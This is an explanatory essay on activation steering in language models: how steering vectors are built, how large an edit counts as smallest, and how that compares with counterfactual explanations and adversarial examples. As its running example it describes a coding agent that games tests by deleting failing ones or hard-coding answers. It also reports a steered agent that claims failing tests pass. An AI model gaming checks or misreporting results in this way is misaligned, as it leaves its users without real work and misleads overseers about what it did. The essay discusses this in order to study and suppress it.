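# What counts as the smallest edit to a language model's internal states

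## Editing a model's activations, and why the size of the edit matters

A large language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To do this, it first computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it works out afresh on every run. Activation steering changes some of those numbers during the run in order to change what the model writes. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a way of adapting a model, alongside the more familiar methods of fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the parameters set by training), and prompting, which changes the input. Steering requires changing neither, and a developer can switch it off from one token to the next.

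Much of the interest in editing activations comes from safety. If developers can identify what happens inside a model when it misbehaves, a small edit might suppress the misbehaviour and leave its other behaviour unchanged. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes the field's goal in roughly these terms, as producing a desired behaviour while preserving performance in other domains. But "small" can mean that the edit is a small vector, that it has little effect on the next word, or that it leaves the model in a state it could have reached unaided. An edit that is small in one sense isn't always small in the others.

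A coding agent might be asked to fix a bug and pass a set of tests that it must not change. If the tests contradict one another, no honest fix can pass them all, and the agent should report that. Quite often it deletes the failing test or hard-codes the expected answer instead. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing the task. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, and Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, both try to suppress it by steering.

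### Layers, the residual stream and activations

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

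An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer for one token. A natural state is an activation that arises from ordinary input without intervention. An edit is the difference between the changed activation and the original.

Layers add to the stream and seldom erase what is already there, so an edit made at layer 35 remains in later layers unless one of them cancels it. Each layer also contains attention, which copies information from one token's stream into another's, so the change also spreads to later tokens. Editing one vector can therefore affect much of the computation that follows.

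### How researchers make a steering vector

Steering relies on the working assumption that a concept such as cheating or politeness corresponds at least roughly to a direction in the space of activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give the simplest method for finding such a direction in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run the model on the prompt "Love" and then on "Hate", record the activations at one chosen layer, and subtract the second set from the first to get a steering vector. While the model processes a user's prompt, they multiply that vector by a strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.

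The difference in activations between a single pair of prompts reflects many incidental features of those prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the difference over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one for an answer that shows the behaviour and one for an answer that shows its opposite. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, subtracting their activations cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. The result is the difference-of-means steering vector, which is the average activation over examples with the behaviour minus the average over examples without it.

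Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the model's activations are (5, 6) and (3, 4) on two passages where it decides to cheat, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) on two where it declines. The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, 4), which points from declining towards cheating. Its length is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5. Dividing the vector by 5 gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, u = (0.6, 0.8).

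The choice of comparison set matters more than it seems to. Meek and colleagues found that passages where the model decides to cheat have much in common with passages where it refuses, since both come at a moment of decision, usually just before the model acts. Comparing cheating with all other text would have produced a vector that partly represents "about to do something". They compared it with refusal instead, which removes most of what the two kinds of passage share.

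### Adding a direction and removing one

Addition is the simpler edit. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues give the example of a user who proposes to eat only dessert at every meal. The model calls this a great idea when a sycophancy vector is added, and politely disagrees when the same vector is subtracted. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) notes that the intended behaviour does not appear if the strength is too low, and that the model's performance collapses if it is too high.

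Removing a direction from an activation requires its projection, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. We compute the projection by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. For the activation h = (2, 6) and the cheating direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. Subtracting 6 times u from h leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection on u is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0. The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. This is usually called directional ablation, and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) writes it as x − r rᵀx, where x is the activation and r is the direction.

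Addition moves every activation by the same amount. Subtracting 3u lowers the projection of the activation above from 6 to 3, but it also lowers a harmless activation's projection from 1 to −2. Ablation moves each activation by its own projection, so the harmless one moves by only 1.

Zero may not be the right target for the projection. In the example, the average for honest passages, (1, 1), has a projection of 1.4, so removing the projection entirely overshoots that average. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a variant that sets the projection to the average level of the negative examples, which shortens the edit to h from 6 to 4.6. Both versions remove the excess, and choosing between them depends on what we think the edit should preserve.

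### The lowest cost for a required effect

All of this is an instance of one general problem, which is to choose the smallest of the many edits that produce a required effect.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, state a version with exact mathematics. Write δ for the edit, q for a vector that records how fast a concept's score rises in each direction, and ρ for the change in score that is wanted. The requirement is q·δ = ρ, where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add as in a projection. The cost is ½ δᵀMδ, where M is a table of prices for moving in the various directions. When M has an inverse, the cheapest edit that meets the requirement is

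δ = ρ M⁻¹q / (q·M⁻¹q).

Which edit counts as smallest depends on how much weight each direction gets. Suppose an activation has two entries, the score is their sum, and an edit must raise the score by 2. The edits (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1.6, 0.4) all qualify. If both entries have equal weight, we can measure an edit's size by the sum of its squared changes, which gives 4, 2 and 2.72, so (1, 1) is smallest. If changes to the second entry instead get four times the weight, (1, 1) has size 5, while (1.6, 0.4) has size 3.2 and is the smallest edit that qualifies, even though it is the longer vector. Wang and colleagues write of M, which sets these weights, "Which M to use is the entire question." Common additive methods in effect weight every direction equally, usually without comment.

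The requirement is also open to choice, and there are other ways to trade off an edit's effect against its disturbance to the model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maximises a reward minus a multiple of the disturbance, so neither the effect nor the disturbance is fixed in advance. The multiple determines how much disturbance is acceptable for each unit of reward. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026), which studies game-playing programs rather than language models, sets a limit on the disturbance and scales the edit to reach it.

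### What the edit has to achieve

One kind of requirement concerns the score of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some attribute from the activation. In *LiSeCo* (2024), Cheng and Amo Alonso choose a range of acceptable scores and compute the shortest edit that brings the score into that range. If the score is already acceptable, the edit is zero. The method's guarantee covers the probe's score, but extending it to the text the model writes requires what they call rigid assumptions.

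*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the direction that best detects made-up answers lies about 83 degrees from the direction that best controls them, so a step of length 1 along the first moves only about 0.12 along the second. For the format of an answer, the angle is near zero, so one edit can both satisfy a detector and change behavior. An edit that satisfies a detector for cheating may therefore change the agent's conduct a lot or very little, and the detector's output can't show which.

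The alternative is to require a change in behaviour. In the coding case, the requirement might limit how often the agent tampers with the tests. The limit has to be on frequency because models choose their tokens partly at random. This is closer to what people care about, but checking it takes many full runs, and someone still has to define the behaviour. Entesari and colleagues use an external evaluator to score the finished output, and they note that optimising against an imperfect evaluator can favour outputs that exploit it. If the evaluator rewarded passing the tests, the search would favour edits that lead the agent to cheat.

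### Where to measure the cost

The most direct way to edit a model's internal state is to change an activation vector. The size of the edit is then the length of the change, or some other distance between the original and edited vectors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, object that length counts all directions equally, although a step in some directions disturbs many more of the model's other concepts than a step of the same length in others.

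The size of an edit can also be measured by where the edited activation ends up relative to the states the model naturally produces. One way to describe those states is with covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose the natural states are (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so each entry averages 2. The covariance is found by subtracting the average from each entry, multiplying the two differences for each state, and averaging the products, which gives (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. It is positive because the entries rise together. Adding (1, 1) to the state (3, 3) gives (4, 4), which is a natural state, while adding (1, −1), an edit of the same length, gives (4, 2), which the model never produces. A covariance matrix lists the covariances for all pairs of entries. The second-moment matrix, which Nguyen and colleagues use to measure edits, is calculated the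 same way but without subtracting the averages, which gives 6.5 for this pair.

Some measures of edit size penalize changes most in directions where activations are usually large. Someone worried about unnatural states would probably penalize changes most where activations naturally vary little, because even a small change there can produce a state the model doesn't normally reach. Researchers who study counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to an input that would have altered a classifier's decision, have long disagreed about whether to prefer proximity (closeness to the original) or plausibility (closeness to what occurs naturally).

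A third place to measure the size of an edit is the model's output, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the token's two probabilities, weighted by the token's probability under the first distribution. If the model gives "pass" and "fail" 50 per cent each before the edit, and 90 and 10 per cent after it, the divergence from the original distribution to the edited one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With the edited distribution first, it is about 0.37. Wang and colleagues put the original distribution first, and Entesari and colleagues put the edited one first, but the order makes little difference for small edits. The divergence is zero when the probabilities don't change, so an edit that raises every token's score by the same amount has zero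 divergence, however long its vector is.

All three measures so far concern a single activation, but a deployed edit acts on many. For example, in a text of 100 tokens, five might have a projection of 6 on the cheating direction and the rest a projection of 1. Subtracting 2u everywhere brings the five down to 4 but also moves the other 95 unnecessarily, for a total movement of 200. Meek and colleagues use a cap, which lowers a projection only when it exceeds a threshold. A cap with a threshold of 4 also brings the five down to 4, but the total movement is only 10. Both edits make the same change to each of those five tokens, so measuring the change to just one of them would not show the difference.

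### What counts as a collateral effect

Each of these measures stands in for an edit's collateral effects, which are harder to measure. A collateral effect is any change in the model's behaviour or abilities other than the required one. For the coding agent, some would clearly be damage, such as worse code on solvable tasks, muddled tool calls, or a refusal to edit a test file when the user has asked for that. Others could be good or bad. An agent that no longer cheats might keep trying honest fixes for much longer, which its owner could welcome or find expensive, but this would be a collateral effect either way because it was not part of the required change.

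Edits are awkward to assess when a side effect produces the required effect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtract a direction that represents "this task is going badly". Subtracting a moderate amount makes the agent cheat less often, and it still recognises that the tests are impossible to satisfy. Subtracting more stops the cheating entirely, but the agent then mostly reports failing tests as passing, even right after a message that they have failed. A requirement that covers only tampering would count this larger edit as a complete success.

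## Nearest or most plausible: the dispute over counterfactual explanations

Researchers faced the choice between a small edit and a natural-looking one some years earlier, when they were changing the inputs of classifiers. In their standard example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that its software would have approved her if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, and ideally it gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

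*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people who face automated decisions. An applicant can use one to understand the decision, contest it (perhaps the bank has her income wrong) or do better next time, all without knowing how the software works.

### Finding the nearest change

Write x for the original application, x′ for the changed one, f for the model's score, y′ for the score the applicant needs, and d for a distance between applications. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

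λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which Wachter and colleagues count as an advantage, since an applicant may find one change easier to make than another.

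Their suggested distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and adds up the results. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The median income is £30,000, the incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, and the median of those differences is £10,000. Raising an applicant's income by £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance. If the median absolute deviation for the number of open loans is 1, paying off one loan adds 1, so it counts as a smaller change than the increase in income.

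How much depends on the distance is clear from their test on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and then searched for the nearest change that would give each student an average prediction. These are the results for two of the students, neither of whom had their race changed:

| Distance | Student with grades 3.7, exam 48.0 | Student with grades 2.7, exam 18.3 |
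|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | grades 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | grades 3.5, exam 33.1 | grades 2.9, exam 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by spread | grades 3.7, exam 32.4 | grades 2.7, exam 34.9 |

American grade averages normally run from 0 to about 4, so −1.6 and 8.4 are nonsense. The unscaled distance treats one point of grade average and one exam point as equally large, although grades vary over a much smaller range. With the scaled distances, the exam score changes instead, and with the last one the grades don't change at all. Every row uses the same network and students.

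### Lewis on closeness

Wachter and colleagues call the ideal answer the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. This definition leaves open what makes one world more similar to ours than another.

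Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, considers an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would reliably launch a nuclear attack. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fades in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's account seems to give the wrong answer.

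Lewis replies by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button, assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic. In the first, history matches ours exactly until just before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain in violation of our laws. Events then run lawfully and the war follows. The second world has no violation, but its past differs from ours all the way back. The third adds another small violation to the first, which stops the signal, but fingerprints and memories remain, so its later history doesn't match ours exactly. The fourth removes every trace as well, which takes a huge number of separate violations.

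The counterfactual comes out true only if the world with one small violation and a war is the closest. Lewis therefore ranks the kinds of similarity as follows:

1. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law matters most.
2. Next comes making the region of exact match in space and time as large as possible.
3. Avoiding small, local violations comes third.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all, even where we care about those facts a great deal.

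On this ranking, an exact match of the past outweighs the destruction of civilisation. Lewis doesn't claim that this is what people normally mean by similar. He starts from counterfactuals that people accept, works back to a ranking that makes them true, and expects other contexts to need other rankings. But Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (online 2022), argues that in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes, Lewis's analysis fails to show, as he wanted, that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse.

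Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of a closest world but not the ranking of worlds. Their distance measure compares two lists of features, without accounting for laws or history. They let the choice of distance depend on the case, and note that philosophers have long debated it without agreeing.

### Nearest changes and adversarial examples

Attackers also search for the nearest change that flips a classifier's output. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues describe such an example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

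Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, make the connection exact for scores that are locally linear. Let w record how fast the score rises with each feature, so that a change δ raises the score by w·δ, and let m be the rise that the applicant needs. The task is to minimise (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Here λ is the price of distance, so it has to shrink where Wachter's λ has to grow. The best change is

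δ = m w / (‖w‖² + λ),

which approaches m w/‖w‖² as λ goes to zero. With w = (2, 1) and m = 5, the limit is (2, 1), and it raises the score by 4 + 1 = 5. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, takes this same step towards the point where the decision flips. It is also the cheapest edit in the formula of Wang and colleagues when every direction has equal weight, so the simplest steering edit, the simplest explanation and a standard attack are all the same vector.

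One reply, from Browne and Swift (2020) in *Semantics and explanation*, is that explanations and attacks are formally equivalent but differ in what their changes mean to people. An applicant can make sense of a £15,000 rise, but not of a slight brightening of 300 pixels.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disputes that the two are equivalent. If a classifier of handwritten digits were never wrong, we could still look for the image nearest to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9, and that image would really be a 9. It would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. In Freiesleben's version of the loan case, an applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has, which makes her no more likely to repay. Whether a nearest change deceives the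 classifier therefore depends on the correct classification of the changed case, which the minimisation doesn't take into account.

For images, the smallest change that alters the model's label usually produces an adversarial example, an input that fools the model. Freiesleben argues that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and that images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to resemble nothing in the training data, and the model's label for it is a guess. Researchers still dispute why adversarial examples exist, and Freiesleben also describes a rival view, that they exploit patterns that do predict the class but that people don't use.

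A search for the nearest counterfactual can return something that no real case resembles. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a finding that in some domains 30 per cent of the explanations from such methods fell outside the distribution of the data. Wachter and colleagues also saw this problem, and wrote that finding a possible world is at least as important as finding a close one. They thought that counterfactuals for images would stay unreliable until researchers could better describe the space of real images.

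### Measuring plausibility

Many later methods add a requirement that the changed input be plausible. There are three common ways to measure this.

Density is how common inputs are near x′. A method can estimate density from the training data and reject any x′ where it is too low. The local outlier factor compares the density around x′ with the density around its neighbours, so a rare kind of input doesn't count as strange merely for being rare.

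The strictest rule, which is also simpler to compute, chooses x′ as the closest training example with the desired label. A looser rule allows invented inputs but measures how far each one is from the nearest real examples.

Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the copy produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on real cases, the network rebuilds familiar inputs well but unfamiliar ones badly. Some methods also search among the compressed lists, so that every candidate is something the network can produce.

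Anyone who asks for the most plausible change has to specify a measure of plausibility, because the same method can score best on one measure and worst on another. Delaney and colleagues compared four methods on images of handwritten digits. Revise, which searches among compressed representations of images, did best on the local outlier factor, scoring 0.32 against 0.04 for the plain nearest-change method (higher is more typical). They also measured how confidently the classifier assigned each changed image to its new class, averaging over runs with random parts of the network switched off. Revise came last with 0.33, while the nearest-change method scored 0.62. Revise also did worst on a test based on reconstruction error.

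### What plausibility costs

A plausible change often alters more than the decision requires. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 60 thousand pounds, and an applicant has an income of 30 thousand and savings of 10 thousand. Measured in thousands of pounds, the shortest change that gets her approved adds 10 to each and has length 14.1. If the nearest approved customer on file has an income of 50 and savings of 15, matching that customer adds 20 and 5, and the change has length 20.6. This explanation is realistic, but following it would take 5 thousand pounds more than she needs for approval.

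The extra changes can also mislead. Suppose the model uses only income, and people with higher incomes in the bank's records usually own their homes. A plausible explanation may then both raise the applicant's income and make her a homeowner. She would reasonably conclude that owning a home helps, but the explanation includes it only because of the pattern in the bank's records. Freiesleben similarly argues that if an explanation changes a woman's record to a man's along with the features that mattered, gender looks like a cause of the decision even if the model doesn't use it. A nearest change avoids this because any unnecessary alteration would make it larger.

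Implausible changes can even be the informative ones. In the law student test, the search changed every Black student's race to white but did not change any white student's race to Black. Students can't change their race, and many later methods hold it fixed to keep their explanations realistic, but these changes revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. Adversarial examples are also poor advice, but they accurately show what the model would do.

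A plausibility requirement does not reliably separate explanations from attacks either, because attackers can impose it too. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one method for realistic explanations and one for "natural" adversarial examples solve the same problem if both use the same generative model and may change every feature. They also compared the methods on records of criminal defendants and of workers' incomes, using neural network classifiers. They ranked the features by how each method changed them, and the correlations between the two methods' rankings were 1.00 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The correlations between nearest-change explanations and DeepFool attacks were 0.97 and 0.93.

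### Experiments with people

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more from the closest counterfactual explanations or from plausible ones, and expected the plausible ones to teach more. They recruited 100 people online to play a game about feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank under a hidden rule. Plant 2 helped only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4, or four or more of plant 5. After every second round, one group saw the better diet closest to their own choice, and the other saw a better diet taken from the model's training data.

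After removing careless players, Kuhl and colleagues had 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group's packs were significantly larger in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations, but the difference over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.11). Players in both groups found the explanations about equally useful. The closest group was no better at naming the plants that mattered, averaging 2.85 correct answers out of five against 3.21 for the plausible group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would give 2.5.

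This is decent evidence against making explanations longer than they need to be, but weaker evidence against plausibility. The full dataset contained every possible diet equally often. Kuhl and colleagues then kept only a small sample of it, which made the two kinds of explanation differ. No diet was more natural than any other, so "plausible" meant only that a diet happened to be in the sample. Players in that group had the disadvantage of a larger change without any benefit that realism might bring in a familiar domain. Kuhl and colleagues make a similar point, noting that newcomers to an alien zoo have no idea what is normal there.

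People asked to make counterfactuals edit differently from nearest-change algorithms. Delaney and colleagues showed 42 students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, and asked them to edit each image to help the classifier label it correctly. The students changed the images far more than the nearest-change method did. The half who were told to make the smallest possible changes altered less than the others but still more than the algorithm. The classifier's average confidence was 0.94 for the students' versions and 0.62 for the algorithm's. In a smaller test, five people edited simple sketches, including a helicopter that the classifier had labelled a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found an answer altered a few scattered pixels.

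Some of that gap comes from the task. The students had a pen and an eraser, which can't make the faint adjustments across many pixels that an algorithm can. They also knew the correct answer and were repairing a mistake, so the obvious fix was to draw a better 5. Delaney and colleagues then averaged all the responses to each image before scoring them, which smooths out individual quirks and probably makes the result look more typical. The study shows that people don't think of a helpful change as the shortest one, but it didn't test whether they would learn more from the changes they drew.

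### Boundary distance and local support

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measure proximity and plausibility together on vectors inside models, which brings the dispute much closer to steering. They freeze a network that turns images or text into vectors, train a linear classifier on the vectors, and then try to change the classifier's decision by moving a vector within a fixed radius.

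Two numbers are calculated for each vector. The first is the approximate distance to the decision boundary, which is the gap between the top two classes' scores divided by the rate at which that gap can close. If the gap is 6 and closes by 2 per unit moved, the boundary is about 3 units away. The second number measures local support. It is the distance from the vector to the 20th nearest training example of the class it needs to reach, so a small value means at least 20 real examples of that class are nearby.

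Searches that changed the decision sometimes ended where there were few real examples, so crossing the boundary did not guarantee a natural result. The two numbers together predicted how often the search succeeded and how far it had to go better than boundary distance alone. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor. On handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracy differed by one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search succeeded.

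I would be wary of that last comparison.

All the networks tested on a dataset shared one search radius, but a unit of distance may not mean the same thing in two different networks. Boundary distance is also expected to predict success when the classifier is linear. The result from retraining only the classifier, with the vectors kept fixed, is more informative. Accuracy barely moved, but the success rate changed substantially. Because the real examples stayed in the same places, a measure of plausibility based on them alone would not have captured this difference between classifiers.

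### Backtracking

All these methods change the input without accounting for how it came about. A backtracking counterfactual also changes the earlier causes, so that the result arises in the normal way. Lewis gives the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still angry. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help him. Lewis accepts that this second, backtracking reasoning can be right in special contexts, but in the ordinary reading the past stays the same and Jim somehow overcomes his pride.

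For the loan, the ordinary reading raises only the income on the form, even if nobody in the applicant's job earns £45,000. A backtracking explanation also changes what could have led her to earn that much. This might mean a different career, along with the age, qualifications and debts that usually go with it. Wachter and colleagues suggest combining changes in income and career for realism, but they don't require a causal model, because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. However, backtracking changes so much at once that the applicant can't tell which entry made the difference.

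The equivalent for a language model is to change the prompt and let the model compute a new activation. The new state is natural because the model produced it, but it also reflects everything else that differs between the two prompts. Steering is closer to Lewis's ordinary reading. It leaves everything the model computed before the edit unchanged, introduces one small violation at a chosen layer, and lets the model's usual computation continue from there.

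### What carries over to activations

Counterfactual explanation and activation editing share the basic problem of getting a required effect with the smallest change. The measures of plausibility also carry over, since density, nearest real cases and reconstruction error can all be calculated for activations. The worry about adversarial examples applies too, because the shortest edit that produces the required detector output may do little else. Freiesleben's test for a deception needs adjusting, however, because an activation has no true label that a person can check, as a changed image does. The closest substitute is the model's later behavior.

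Nobody has to act on a steering edit, or even understand it, so the main reason for changing only a few features doesn't apply. Neither does the reason for avoiding features that a person can't alter. Making small changes to thousands of entries is no harder than changing one. The experiments with people measured what they learned or drew, so they provide little evidence about steering. There is also no need to offer several alternatives, because a running model needs one edit at a time.

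The objection that plausible explanations describe the data instead of the model is also much weaker for internal states. The model itself produces its natural states, so staying near them does reflect something about the model. The objection to needless changes becomes stronger, because any needless change made in steering could be an unwanted side effect.

A loan classifier scores the changed application once, so the worst an absurd application can produce is a useless explanation. An edited activation passes to later layers, which were trained on natural states, and a strange one could have effects there that no score at the edited layer would reveal. Plausibility therefore has a practical purpose in editing that it lacks in explanation. These later effects also make Lewis's ranking a poor guide to choosing edits. Lewis wanted to know what would follow from a small violation, and gave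 almost no weight to whether what followed resembled what actually happened. A developer who steers a model wants the later effects to differ only in the required respect.

Steering also repeats the edit, often at every token of a long answer. A counterfactual explanation compares one original with one alternative, and the original remains available to check. But once a steering edit changes one word of the answer, the model computes all later activations from a different text. By the 500th token there may be no original activation to compare with the edited one, because the unedited model would have been writing something else.

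## Distances between the original and the edited activation

Distances between the original and the edited activation differ in how much weight they give to movement in each direction. One formula gives the smallest edit for every choice of these weights.

### Deriving the cheapest edit

Wang and colleagues look for the smallest edit δ that satisfies q·δ = ρ, measuring size by ½δᵀMδ. The factor of ½ doesn't affect which edit is smallest, so we can drop it and use δᵀMδ. We assume that M is symmetric and that δᵀMδ > 0 for every nonzero δ.

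Suppose δ is the cheapest edit, and consider a small extra movement η that leaves the score alone, so that q·η = 0. Adding η changes the cost by 2η·Mδ, plus a much smaller term in η squared. If η·Mδ were not zero, a small step along η or against it would lower the cost, and δ would not be the cheapest after all. So Mδ must be at right angles to every η that is at right angles to q, which means that Mδ points along q itself. Writing Mδ = cq gives δ = cM⁻¹q, and the requirement then fixes c at ρ/(q·M⁻¹q). This is the formula they give:

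δ = ρM⁻¹q / (q·M⁻¹q).

Any other edit that meets the requirement equals this δ plus some nonzero η with q·η = 0. Its squared length is δᵀMδ + ηᵀMη, and the second term is positive, so δ is the smallest edit. The squared length of δ is ρ²/(q·M⁻¹q), which quadruples when the required effect ρ doubles.

If every direction has equal weight, M is the identity matrix and the formula becomes ρq/‖q‖². *Where Paths Split* (2026) derives this version for steering a model's moral reasoning. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses it in models that read both images and text, but only when a score falls below a threshold. If the score is 2 below the threshold and rises by 4 per unit moved along q, the edit has length 0.5.

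### One covariance matrix, two opposite edits

Suppose activations have two independent entries with mean zero and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. Their covariance matrix Σ has the variances, 4 and 0.25, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the sum of the entries and has to rise by 2, so q = (1, 1) and ρ = 2.

Setting M = Σ penalizes movement more in directions where activations vary a lot. Then M⁻¹q = (0.25, 4), and the smallest edit is about (0.12, 1.88). Setting M = Σ⁻¹ penalizes movement more in directions where activations vary little. The quantity being minimized is then the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in standard deviations of the data, and the smallest edit is about (1.88, 0.12).

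| M | Cheapest edit | Squared length | Cost with M = Σ | Cost with M = Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (1, 1) | 2 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Σ | (0.12, 1.88) | 3.56 | 0.94 | 14.18 |
| Σ⁻¹ | (1.88, 0.12) | 3.56 | 14.18 | 0.94 |

The square root of the last column gives the size of each edit in standard deviations. The edit for M = Σ is about 3.8 standard deviations long, because it moves the second entry by 1.88 and that entry's standard deviation is about 0.5. The edit for M = Σ⁻¹ is only 0.97 standard deviations long. Both edits meet the requirement exactly, but each has about 15 times the squared length of the other when measured with the other's M.

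Choosing M = Σ or M = Σ⁻¹ favors opposite edits, though both choices are plausible. M = Σ discourages movement along the directions in which the data vary most. It assumes that these directions carry a lot of information that later layers use, so moving along them disturbs many things, while a low-variance direction can absorb the edit. M = Σ⁻¹ favors movement along the high-variance directions, on the assumption that later layers process common values well and unfamiliar ones badly.

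Either assumption can fail. Activations from natural text might vary a great deal along a direction that separates cooking from law, so moving along it would produce an ordinary activation that belongs to a text on the wrong subject. Activations may vary little along another direction because the model doesn't use it, or because later layers respond to tiny differences in it. The covariance matrix can't distinguish these cases, since it describes only the activations at one layer and not what later layers do with them.

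Replacing the covariance matrix with the second-moment matrix can also change which edit is smallest, because the second-moment matrix also penalizes movement along the average activation. If the two entries in the example have averages of 0 and 3 instead of both averaging 0, the covariances stay the same, but the second moment of the second entry rises from 0.25 to 9.25. The smallest edit becomes about (1.40, 0.60), because changing the second entry now counts more than changing the first by the same amount, when it previously counted far less.

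### When the choice of weights makes no difference

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) build a steering vector from examples of refusal and compliance in the model's own fine-tuning data in the usual way, by subtracting one average activation from the other. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other direction gives a shorter path from an activation to the boundary between refusing and complying.

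The proof measures displacement by ordinary length. It assumes that natural states form an ellipsoid around their average, with equal density at equal Mahalanobis distance, and that a flat boundary separates the two classes without error. It also assumes that the direction perpendicular to this boundary is an axis of the ellipsoid (an eigenvector of Σ).

The theorem's result follows mostly from that last assumption, that q lies along an axis. In the two-entry example, the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If q lies along an axis, multiplying it by Σ or Σ⁻¹ changes its length but not its direction, so all three choices of M give the same edit. With q = (1, 0), each gives (2, 0). The theorem therefore covers exactly the case in which the choice of M doesn't affect the edit. Bodin and colleagues call the assumption mild because q can lie along any axis, including one with little variation. But there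 are only as many axes as entries in the activation (unless some variances are equal), and it isn't obvious why the direction for refusal should lie along one.

If we drop the assumption about axes and keep the ellipsoid, the difference between the two averages points along Σq. In the example, Σq is (4, 0.25), and scaling it to meet the requirement gives (1.88, 0.12). So on data of this shape, the scaled difference-of-means vector is the smallest edit in standard deviations but not in plain length.

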